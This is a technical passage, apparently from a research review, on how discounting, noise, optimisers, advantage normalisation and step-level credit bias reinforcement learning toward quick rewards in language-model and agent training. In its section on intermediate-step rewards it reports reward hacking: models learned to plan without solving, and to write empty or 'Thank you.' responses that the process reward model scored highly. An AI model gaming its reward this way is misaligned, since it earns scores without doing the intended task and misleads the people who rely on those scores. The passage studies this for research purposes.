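The gain from setting λ below 1 also varies between experiments. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95 added 12 points in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, while the length-dependent λ added 0.1 points in Gong and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues tested a fuller training recipe that includes a length-dependent λ, and it scored 2.6 points below plain PPO on the smaller model and 0.1 points above it on the larger one. Differences in critic quality could explain the variation, but nobody has directly compared the critics from the three studies.

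### The case for weighting recent actions more

Recency weighting has a theoretical justification as well as a drawback. The recency heuristic assigns credit for an outcome mainly to recent actions, because causes and effects tend to be close together in time. In *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, Daley, Machado and White (2024) studied the effect of breaking this heuristic in a critic's learning rule. They considered rules that update a prediction with a weighted sum of the temporal-difference errors that follow, where the weights can follow any pattern across those errors.

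If the weights never increase with delay, the critic provably converges to the correct values under standard conditions, including a discount factor below 1. If the weights do increase, it may diverge. A counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both values should be zero. At each step, the system stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and otherwise switches. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rule ignores the current error and uses only the next one.

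The next error usually belongs to the other state, so if one value is too high and the other too low, each state tends to receive the correction meant for its neighbour. Each full expected update to both states widens the gap between their values by about 21%. The predictions diverge unless the two values start equal, even though the example has no sampling noise or neural network.

The theorem does not require late rewards to count for less, because its weights apply to prediction errors rather than to rewards. Every rule that satisfies its condition converges to the same correct values, in which only the chosen γ discounts late rewards. Equal weights also satisfy the condition, so training a critic with λ = 1, as Yuan and colleagues did, is consistent with the theorem. The theorem does not cover the policy update, where λ below 1 can do harm while the critic is still wrong.

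Daley and colleagues also found that the weights need not fall at every step. On a 19-state random walk, they compared the usual smooth decay with weights that stay level for three or five steps before dropping, adjusting λ so that all versions had the same guaranteed rate of convergence. The stepped weights performed as well as smooth decay at small learning rates and better at large ones. Cutting the weights off after 10 or 20 steps made learning worse at large learning rates. They conclude that the advantage comes from a long tail, which carries information about late rewards further back. They also prove that, for the same guaranteed convergence rate, a longer tail does not raise the upper bound on the variance. The stepped weights follow the same pattern as segmental estimation with equal segments, which did not improve results in the language-model experiments, so the random-walk result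 may not carry over to policy updates in long answers.

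## Does a weak or noisy signal change what is learned, or only how fast?

Noise that averages to zero favours neither the immediate reward nor the delayed one. If the expected update points towards B, the policy will learn to wait, given enough episodes. On this view, variance affects how many episodes training takes but not what the policy finally learns.

The objection relies on the difference between biased and slow learning. Biased updates point the wrong way on average, so longer training only strengthens the wrong choice. Learning is merely slow when updates are small or noisy but point the right way on average, and the policy then still reaches the better action with enough data. In the undiscounted A/B choice, incidental rewards can obscure the push towards B in any one batch, but they cannot reverse it on average.

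### What the convergence results promise

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote a standard bound on the average improvement from one update:

expected improvement ≥ α‖g‖² − ½Lα² × (‖g‖² + variance).

Here g is the true gradient, α is the learning rate, and L limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term grows with α and the penalty grows with α², so a low enough learning rate always gives an improvement on average. With an incidental variance of 100 and one episode per update, the highest learning rate that guarantees this is 401 times lower than it would be without noise. With 100 episodes per update, it is only 5 times lower.

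Bandits are tasks with a single decision. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the basic policy gradient reaches the best action in these tasks with a small constant learning rate and no added noise reduction. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate. If the incidental rewards are limited in size, the A/B choice is a bandit with the return as its reward, so noise alone cannot make A the final choice.

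The guarantee assumes that training continues indefinitely, the policy learns from its own samples, each step is proportional to an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and each action has its own weight. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) allows actions to share weights in a linear model, under further assumptions. For tasks with many steps, the proof by Agarwal and colleagues needs exact gradients and episodes that can start in any state. Neural networks trained for a limited time on sampled data meet few of these conditions.

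### Stopping before the slow reward has an effect

In the A/B choice, stopping training early leaves the policy undecided rather than short-sighted. If the learning rate is low enough to keep the odds of choosing A near even, fewer than half of runs lean towards A, and that share shrinks as training continues.

Early stopping does favour the quick reward if the policy can learn to collect it sooner. In Key-to-Door, an agent may learn to collect the apples long before it learns to pick up the key. Where the rewards conflict, the update favours A until the policy can collect B's late reward reliably enough. If training stops before then, the policy will prefer A, although further training might have reversed the preference.

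An experiment with language models shows a similar order of learning. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps the model earned almost the full length reward, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy later recovered, so anyone who stopped the run at step 100 would have misjudged how training would continue.

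Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question, accuracy began to fall again after about 400 training steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had more effect. With GDPO, the researchers' own method, this change raised accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%.

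Both rewards in this experiment arrive at the end of the answer, so they differ in difficulty but not in timing. The early-stopping explanation follows from the arithmetic, and the experiment makes it credible, but neither isolates the effect of delay.

### Adam and noisy weights

Most neural-network training uses Adam or a close relative instead of plain gradient steps. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square, and moves the weight by α × m/√v. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, showed that the direction of this step is the sign of m, and that its size relative to α is approximately

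1 / √(1 + variance / mean²).

Adam therefore takes smaller steps on weights with noisier gradients. Suppose the two rewards in the A/B example act on separate weights, with the averages and variances from the earlier section on noise.

| | Average gradient | Variance, one episode | Adam step, one episode | Adam step, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
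| Delayed and incidental rewards | +0.5 | 25.25 | +0.10 | +0.71 |

A plain gradient step moves the delayed reward's weight twice as far as the immediate reward's weight. With one episode per update, Adam moves the delayed reward's weight only a seventh as far as the immediate one's. Larger batches shrink this gap but do not restore the two-to-one ratio, because Adam divides out the size of the average gradient. Without noise, both weights would move equally far.

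The effect on behaviour depends on what the weights control. If each governs a separate decision, both decisions improve, but the one with the late reward improves more slowly. If both rewards act on the same weight, as in the original A/B choice, Adam's step depends only on their total. The average gradient is then +0.25 with a variance of 25, so the step favours B both for one episode (+0.05) and for a batch of 100 (+0.45).

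A reversal can occur only when separate weights later act together. Suppose the policy learns to choose A for a quick reward in one situation and B for a late reward in another, using a separate weight for each. In a new situation, it adds the two weights. The sum is +0.25 after one plain gradient step, which favours B, but −0.61 after one Adam step, which favours A. Training in the new situation would provide its own gradient, which could correct the mistake.

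Balles and Hennig acknowledge that shrinking noisy coordinates biases the expected update, but in their experiments on images and text, taking the gradient's sign accounted for most of the difference between Adam and ordinary gradient descent. Using the sign alone wouldn't remove the asymmetry between immediate and delayed rewards. If the noise is normally distributed, the delayed reward's gradient has the right sign in only 54% of single episodes, so most of the steps cancel out.

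#### Cases where Adam ends in the wrong place

Adam can also settle at the wrong value of a single weight. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, constructed a simple problem with a single optimum, which Adam fails to reach. *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Dynamic Bound of Learning Rate* (2019) explains the mechanism in a similar example. A large gradient in the right direction raises v, so Adam shrinks the resulting step too much for it to undo the steps from smaller gradients in the wrong direction.

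A rare late reward could cause the same problem. Suppose a quick reward gives a weight a gradient of −1 in 99 updates out of 100, and a late reward gives it a gradient of +200 in the remaining one. The average gradient is +1.01, so the weight should rise. Whether it does depends on β₂, the share of v that Adam keeps at each update. If we ignore the averaging in m, then over 100 updates at β₂ = 0.9, the late reward moves the weight by about +3α and the quick reward moves it by about −34α, so the weight falls. At the usual β₂ of 0.999, the movements are about +10α and −5α, so the weight rises.

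*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) describes this kind of switch between convergence and divergence as a phase transition in Adam's settings. For any fixed settings within a certain range, there is a problem on which Adam goes to the wrong point. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) adds examples in which no batch smaller than the full data set guarantees convergence. Larger batches therefore do not always ensure convergence, though these problems were built to make Adam fail.

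#### Language models trained without Adam

If Adam's scaling of each weight's update shaped what language models learn from rewards, removing it should change the result. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with plain gradient steps. After GRPO training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 69.5 with AdamW and 70.0 with plain steps when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens. In a 500-step run on a smaller model, plain steps scored 0.6 or 1.5 points lower than AdamW, depending on the length limit.

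They also found that √v varied about 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gradients were also smaller and Adam's scaling depends on relative differences. The similar scores are more informative, but the experiments did not make policies choose between a quick reward and a late one, and two policies with equal scores could still choose differently. Adam's formula implies that it takes smaller steps on weights with noisy gradients, and it has been proved to end at the wrong point on some constructed problems. Either effect could plausibly make a trained policy short-sighted, but this has not been shown.

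### When the policy stops trying the slow option

A policy generates its own training data, so once it favours the quick reward, it collects fewer examples of the slow one to learn from.

#### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied this feedback in a task with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different correct action. The policy has some weights of its own for each situation and one that both share. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and x₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and x₂ = J₂(1 − J₂), then exact gradient steps change J₁ at the rate

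2x₁² − x₁x₂.

The second term comes from the shared weight. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time in one situation and 30% in the other, the higher success rate rises at 0.078 per unit of training time while the lower one falls at 0.005. The weaker skill gets worse until the policy has nearly mastered the stronger one. It then recovers slowly, because its success rate J₁ grows at only about 2J₁². Recovery takes roughly 50 units of time from a success rate of 1%, and 500 from 0.1%.

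The calculation contains no noise, so larger batches would not speed up learning. But the only stable endpoint is success in both situations, so this kind of interference slows learning without biasing it. In simulations, the long plateaus disappeared when the researchers trained a separate network for each situation or sampled actions at random instead of from the policy.

All rewards in this task are immediate, so the result applies to delayed rewards only if they start with a lower success rate, as they often do when several later steps must succeed.

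#### Losing practice at the later steps

The A/B choice shows how much the starting skill matters. Suppose B gives a reward of 2 only if ten later steps all succeed, each with probability q, and one weight controls q. With exact gradients, the policy improves at those steps in proportion to how often it chooses B. The update favours B once q exceeds 0.933.

| Starting q | Lowest probability of choosing B | Training time until the update favours B |
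|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 49% | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | about 0.15% | about 1,400 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, these times correspond to 13 and about 14,000 updates. In both cases the policy eventually turns towards B. But a real run that starts at 0.6 would probably end long before this happened, or its samples would contain too few successes to learn from. The policy would then stay short-sighted, even though in theory it was only learning slowly.

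#### Committing for good

Some algorithms can get permanently stuck on a worse action even though their updates are unbiased. Chung and colleagues studied natural policy gradient, which in a single-decision task divides the update by the probability of the action drawn. In their task, one action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the baseline is fixed at −1. Both rewards are above the baseline, so drawing either action makes it more likely to be drawn again. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action. They also prove that the algorithm has a nonzero chance of choosing the worse action forever.

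This contradicts the simple version of the objection, that an unbiased update must eventually find the better action. The convergence results don't cover natural policy gradient because its variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action on the same task, but they also observe runs that stay near the worse one for a long time.

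Lower variance can lead to a worse result. With three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, natural policy gradient can settle on 0.7 when it uses the baseline with the lowest variance. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance but leads it to the best action with certainty. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the average reward works as a baseline for this algorithm because it makes the updates less aggressive, even though the variance is unbounded with or without it.

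Chung and colleagues came closest to testing quick against slow rewards, using a grid of four rooms. Two rooms next to the start contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1, which is the best choice even after discounting. They used exact action values, so critic errors could not have affected the results. Their agents often got stuck on poor policies when the baseline was low and earned more when it was high, although each pair of baselines they compared had the same variance. The agent with the lowest baseline reached no goal within the time limit, so a preference for nearby rewards does not explain its failure.

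Premature commitment has been both proved and observed, but it does not inherently favour early rewards. In the original A/B choice, the incidental rewards are the same after both actions, so chance would commit the policy to A no more often than to B. The quick option benefits only if it starts with an advantage, for example because the policy can already collect its reward. Chung and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if training keeps sampling every action often enough and corrects for the changed sampling.

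### Normalisation and clipping

The convergence results assume that each update is proportional to the return. GRPO breaks this assumption by dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In a group of two, the advantages then depend only on which reward is higher, so a 1-point difference has the same effect as a 19-point difference.

Suppose A always gives a reward of 1, and B has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 20 later, which averages 2. Without the division, the expected update favours B at every group size. With the division, the update when the policy is equally likely to choose A or B is as follows.

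| Episodes per group | Expected update to θ |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.20 |
| 16 | −0.15 |
| 64 | +0.03 |

In 44% of groups of 16, no episode wins the 20 points. The episodes then differ only in the certain point from A, and the division enlarges that difference to full size. Larger groups would help, but more groups would not, because the error is in the expected update. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same pattern in language models, where minor rewards such as length dominate the advantage when all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong.

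Normalisation can also favour a rare success. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the only correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. The advantage is the same whether the answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which rewards compete rather than on when they arrive.

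Experimental evidence indicates that the division changes what a model learns, not only how fast it learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a bonus for varied answers. For groups of four, theory predicted that training would end at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. The model trained with the division reached 0.695. However, the bonus involved no delay.

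#### Normalising each reward separately

*Decomposer* (2026) warns that a high-variance reward can dominate if engineers add several rewards together before normalising them. *Two is better than one* (2026) found such an imbalance in a model with two rewards, where one influenced the gradient about ten times as strongly as the other. GDPO addresses the problem by normalising each reward separately before adding them.

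For the A/B choice, this remedy would create a bias. At even odds the immediate reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so choosing A is worth 2 in normalised units. If the late reward and the incidental rewards together form the other component, their standard deviation is about 10, and choosing B is worth only 0.2. With large groups, the expected update is

p(1 − p) × ( 2 / √(4p(1 − p) + 100) − 1 / √(p(1 − p)) ),

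which is negative at every p between 0 and 1. Noise here changes the final policy, because it enters the divisor and does not average out. Without the incidental rewards, the two terms cancel exactly, and the update is indifferent between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2. An engineer could correct this by giving the late reward more weight. The result is a calculation, and the GDPO experiments did not test it.

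#### Clipping

PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. They take the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the policy generated the data, and remove the incentive to push that ratio beyond set limits. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the incentive to raise an action's probability within one batch ends at 60% if the action started at 50%, but at 6% if it started at 5%. If B has become rare, clipping could therefore slow its recovery.

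*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping has no effect in the first update on each batch, because the old and new probabilities are equal. Random rewards directly test whether clipping matters in later updates, because without clipping they have no average effect on the policy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports conflicting findings from such experiments, including a claim that clipping strengthens answers the model already tended to give. A preference for quick rewards would follow only if the model started with one, and no experiment described here has tested that.

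### What each explanation predicts

If a trained policy prefers A, changing one part of the training can help identify the cause. The table gives the expected effect of each change on that preference.

| Cause | Larger batch | Longer training | Higher γ | Better critic | No incidental rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ below the critical value | No change | Stronger | Reverses above the critical value | No change | No change |
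| Critic errors with λ below 1 | Little change | Weaker if the critic learns | Little change | Disappears | Weaker if the critic learns faster |
| Noise and early stopping | Weaker | Weaker | May persist longer because of added noise | Weaker if the critic removes noise | Disappears in the A/B choice |
| Adam's smaller steps on noisy weights | Usually weaker | Usually weaker | May be stronger because of added noise | Weaker if the critic removes noise | Weaker; the two weights move equally far |
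| Quick reward learned first | No change | Weaker, perhaps very slowly | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Permanent commitment | Less likely | No change | Little change | Less likely with a value baseline | Less likely, but still possible |
| Each reward normalised separately | No change | Stronger | No change | No change | Becomes indifference between A and B |

Raising γ is the hardest of these tests to interpret, because it restores the weight of late rewards but also adds noise. If the policy still prefers A afterwards, the cause may be the added noise rather than a remaining bias in the update. Increasing the batch size along with γ would help to distinguish the two.

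## Does the asymmetry arise in training language models?

The asymmetry does not arise in the most common set-up, where the model writes a whole response and then receives one reward for it, with the discount factor γ set to 1. Because there is only one reward, training cannot favour earlier rewards over later ones. Differences in delay return when engineers reward intermediate steps, penalise individual tokens, assign credit to an agent's separate steps or cut off long attempts.

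### One reward for the whole response

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and fixed rules gave each response one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format. GRPO uses the mean reward of each question's responses as the baseline, so it needs no critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains that under outcome supervision, every token in a response gets the same advantage.

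In a 10,000-token response that is rewarded only at the end, the first token comes 9,999 steps before the last, but with γ = 1 the reward has full weight for both. The claim about delay compares an immediate reward with a delayed one that follows the same action. That comparison can't be made here, because all the reward that follows a token arrives at the same moment.

A short response also does not gain by reaching its reward sooner. If short answers are right 50% of the time and long ones 60%, the expected update favours long answers, however long they are. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, into the thousands of tokens, whereas a strong pull towards quick rewards would have shortened them. Over the same period, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

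Uniform credit also makes the noise more even across tokens. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, note that the return varies less for later tokens, because the text so far increasingly determines whether the answer will be right. An exact critic would use this to make the updates for late tokens less noisy. GRPO's baseline is accurate only at the start of a response. If half the responses are correct, the reward differs from the baseline by ½ at every token. Rare success still weakens the signal, which is why the curriculum in *h1* helped, but it does so about equally for early and late tokens.

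In PPO, unlike GRPO, the distance to the reward matters when λ is below 1, as in PPO's collapse on long reasoning. When DeepSeek-AI compared the two algorithms on mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and almost as well at λ = 1.

Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried weighting tokens by position. At λ = 0.99, their main method gives the last token a weight of 1 and tokens far from the end a weight of nearly 100, at least in the first update on each batch. One variant does the reverse. They report that every version improved on GRPO, so the results are no evidence that either end of a response needs more weight. Like the outer factor γᵗ, these weights don't affect the balance between one decision's immediate and delayed rewards.

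### One action or many

An engineer can treat a whole response as a single action or treat each token as an action. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that the choice makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score of the response is the sum of the token scores:

- One action: R × (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ)
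- Many actions: G₁ × score₁ + G₂ × score₂ + … + Gₙ × scoreₙ

With a single final reward and no discounting, every Gₜ equals R, and the two lines are identical.

The two versions differ once there are intermediate rewards. Only the many-action version leaves out the rewards that arrived before a token, which lowers its variance. Jang wrote the note to correct his earlier statement that the many-action version has higher variance.

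Longer responses can still give noisier updates. The variance of the sum includes a term for every pair of tokens, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the length. If every response received the same reward, these pair terms would be zero, because each token's score averages to zero whatever text came before it. This noise is the same under both treatments.

Length can also enter through the way the loss takes its averages. The objective in Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, averages over the steps of each episode before averaging over episodes, so each step of a long episode counts for less. Suppose that in the A/B example, without incidental rewards, A ends the episode at once and B takes k further steps. With the average return as the baseline, the expected update becomes

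p(1 − p) × ( p + (1 − p)/(k + 1) ),

where p is again the probability of choosing B. The bracket would be 1 without the averaging. It stays positive at every delay, so the policy still learns to choose B. But if B has become rare, learning slows a great deal. At p = 1% and k = 99, the update is about a fiftieth of its normal size. A loss that averages over all the tokens in the group avoids this.

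### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward model scores each step of a response. If training combines these scores with an outcome reward, an action has rewards at several delays, starting with its own step's score, followed by the scores of later steps and finally the outcome reward. In the process-supervision version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the undiscounted sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

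In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up scores in this way made training collapse. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a data set of human-labelled reasoning steps, and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows one response from their training runs that has a wrong final answer, with each step's score and its advantage before any baseline is subtracted. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out.

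| Step | Score | Advantage from the sum of scores | Advantage from the minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
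| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the rewards are summed, the update makes planning more likely and solving less likely. A response that stopped after step 3 would have scored 2.71, compared with 2.54 for the full attempt. The models learned to plan without solving anything. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

The model learns to stop after the plan because planning scores are reliably high, while attempting the solution risks negative scores. This looks like a preference for early rewards because the planning scores come first. But with γ = 1, stopping there would earn the same total reward if the model received every score at the end. The timing of the scores could affect how fast the model learns this behaviour, but it doesn't create the incentive.

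With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25 whether or not outcome rewards were included, and by step 80 the average result on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. In the run with outcome rewards, only a tenth of the problems had a known answer, and a correct answer earned 1 point, about as much as a single planning step. The outcome reward was therefore small and rare as well as delayed, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these three factors.

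#### Scoring by the worst step

Cheng and colleagues propose crediting the worst step and every step before it with the worst step's score, and giving later steps nothing. In practice they approximate this by giving low scores much more weight in the sum. Extra planning then cannot raise the total. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows.

| Reward | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
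| Outcome only | 48.3 |
| Process scores, worst step | 49.3 |
| Process scores, worst step, plus outcomes for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training with process scores took about 30% as many steps to reach a given accuracy as training with outcome rewards, so dense rewards sped up learning. The mixed run's 5-point lead over outcome rewards is less well supported, because a single test, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those points. On the other two models, the leads were 3.8 and 2.7 points.

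With process scores alone, the model again began to exploit the reward at about step 270, writing empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which gave these responses high scores because it scores each step without information about whether anything follows. The worst-step rule may also have contributed, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the rule favours responses with fewer steps. Outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems held off this behaviour.

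DeepSeek-AI dropped process reward models while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and reward hacking is impossible to prevent once a learned model supplies the scores. The paper reports no figures for these attempts and cautions that their failure does not show the approach is unworkable. DeepSeek-AI also met reward hacking with learned models that score whole responses, and used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage. Those rewards arrive at the end of a response, so early timing cannot explain why learned rewards are exploitable.

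### Penalties on individual tokens

Most training of this kind penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token, in proportion to how much more probable the token has become. Each penalty applies immediately, while the reward for a correct answer comes at the end.

*DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO's penalties add up over a response and may discourage long ones. Suppose the drift averages 0.01 per token (measured as a difference in log-probability) and the penalty coefficient is 0.001, the value DeepSeek-AI used. A 1,000-token response then loses 0.01 points and a 10,000-token response loses 0.1. If the longer response is 5 percentage points more likely to earn a reward of 1, the extra penalty of 0.09 outweighs the gain of 0.05, and the expected update favours the shorter one. The cause is again the total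 penalty, since deducting it all at the end would have the same effect on the final policy.

GRPO includes the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model, in the loss. If the implementation computes this penalty token by token, it penalises an early token for its own drift but not for the drift it causes later. The penalty then has a short horizon, although it concerns closeness to the reference model rather than success at the task.

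### Turns in conversations and tool use

An agent that uses tools acts in turns, each time writing some reasoning and a command and then receiving a result. A conversation is similar, with a person's reply in place of the result. If each turn earns its own reward and the return includes all later rewards undiscounted (γ = 1), delayed rewards count as much as immediate ones. Training on ratings of single replies leaves out the later rewards, and a later section considers how this affects behaviour.

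Many agent tasks still give one reward at the end, and plain GRPO then applies the same advantage to every turn. This makes poor use of the data, because it reinforces useless turns in successful runs and penalises good turns in failed ones. Several recent methods try to credit individual steps, and in doing so bring back discounting.

#### Discounting in step-level credit

GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents, looks for states that several attempts at the same task have in common. At each such state it compares what followed the different actions, using the discounted return from that step. The advantage is

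A = A(episode) + ω × A(step),

where A(episode) is the ordinary GRPO advantage, A(step) is the discounted return relative to the other visits to that state, and ω sets the weight of the second part.

The discounted part can favour a quick action that succeeds less often than a slow one. Suppose the quick action leads to success 5 steps later in 50% of attempts, and the slow action leads to success 20 steps later in 90%. At γ = 0.95, the quick action has a discounted value of 0.39 and the slow one 0.32. The episode part has no discount, so it favours the slow action.

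Whether the combined signal favours waiting depends on how its two parts are mixed. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, a method that sets the mixture separately for each step. The step part gets a weight of 0.75 when a response is as surprising to the model as the episode's average, and a weight of 1 when it is at least twice as surprising. The table gives the slow action's lead over the quick one for large groups in which every attempt reaches this state and half choose each action. Both parts are divided by their standard deviations.

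| Signal | Lead of the slow action |
|---|---|
| Episode part only (GRPO) | +0.87 |
| GiGPO with ω = 1 | +0.65 |
| GACA, response of average surprise | +0.05 |
| GACA, response at least twice as surprising | −0.22 |

The preference reverses in the last row, so the expected update at such a step favours the action that succeeds less often. The size of the effect depends on γ and on the difference between the two delays. If both actions lead to success after the same number of steps, discounting doesn't change which one is better.

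#### Lucky actions

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault in GiGPO, which is that it can favour a rarely tried action because of one lucky success. In the paper's example, eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take one action and six of them succeed, while the eighth takes a different action and also succeeds. Without discounting, GiGPO gives the rare action an advantage of +0.38 and the common one an average of −0.05. The share of states with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, as the policy increasingly repeated the same actions.

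The ECPO method makes two corrections. It first pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average for that state. It then reduces the step credit at states where outcomes vary more among attempts that took the same action than between different actions. In the example, the second correction accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the rare action's advantage. ECPO rescales the estimates after the first correction, which would leave the rare action with an advantage between 1 and 1.4. The second correction multiplies this by at most 0.02.

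ECPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.2 points over GiGPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by 7.3 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points. This kind of luck could help or hurt a slow option that the policy seldom tries, so correcting for it would not necessarily make the agent more patient.

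#### Hindsight with a language model

Tan and colleagues adapt hindsight credit assignment to language-model agents. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model how a successful episode ended and then measures the probability the model assigns to each earlier action. It divides each probability by the episode's average, keeps this ratio within set limits, and multiplies the discounted return by it. The result is the credit for that step, which HCAPO adds to the GRPO advantage.

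HCAPO divides by the episode's average instead of the action's ordinary probability, so an action that made no difference no longer gets a neutral ratio of 1. A routine, easily predicted command gets extra credit even if it contributed nothing. HCAPO also discounts the return, so successes that come sooner get more step credit. Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO encourages concise decisions, which could result from either better credit assignment or this discounting.

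The table gives success rates with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.4% or 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| ECPO | 91.9% | 74.7% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% |

The large improvement comes from replacing uniform credit with some form of step-level credit. The differences between GiGPO, HCAPO and ECPO are small, and on WebShop they are smaller than the gap between the two published figures for GiGPO. HCAPO reached 96.9% on ALFWorld when it also spread credit across neighbouring steps. GACA's figures come from one trained model per size, at the checkpoint that did best in validation. Its comparison figures come from other papers with partly different settings.

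#### Success rates and patience

These experiments measure how often an agent completes its task and never make it choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

The tests of GACA's separate components come closest to isolating the effect of discounting. On ALFWorld, where episodes last at most 50 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.9% of the time with the undiscounted episode part alone and 84.6% with the discounted step part alone. An equal mixture of the two reached 93.1%, and GACA's varying mixture reached 96.9%. Discounting therefore did little visible harm on tasks of this length, though the two parts also differ in noise, which could hide a small effect.

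*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual turns without discounting. As its context fills up, the agent writes summaries that cite the earlier turns it found important. Training compares these citations across successful and failed attempts and adjusts the advantages of the cited turns, so an early search can get extra credit however long ago it happened. On BrowseComp-Plus, an 83-question test of multi-step search, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points (about seven questions) with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points (about five questions) with a 32-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that giving every turn equal credit makes learning from long runs inefficient, but an agent trained that way need not prefer early rewards.

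### Limits on the length of an attempt

Engineers usually stop an attempt after a maximum number of tokens or turns. In *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), an agent that hasn't finished after K turns receives a reward of 0. This kind of limit penalises delay more harshly than discounting does, because a success keeps its full value up to the limit and is worth nothing after it. If B's reward in the A/B example arrives after the limit, B earns 0 and A earns 1. The update then favours A even with γ = 1, and further training under the same limit would not change that.

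R1-Zero's training suggests that limits on response length affect results in practice. DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with different fixed limits on AppWorld and BFCL, two tests of tool use. Success rose with the limit up to a point that depended on the task and then levelled off, while the computation required kept growing. They also cite earlier experiments in which allowing many turns from the start of training led to unproductive actions or collapse. A low limit early in training can therefore help an agent learn, if the limit rises before the slow options become worth taking.

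Their own method adjusts the limit automatically. It finds the length within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished, adds a fixed margin and gradually moves the limit towards that total. On AppWorld, the limit settled in the range where success levels off, whether it started at 10 turns or at 50, and the method used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

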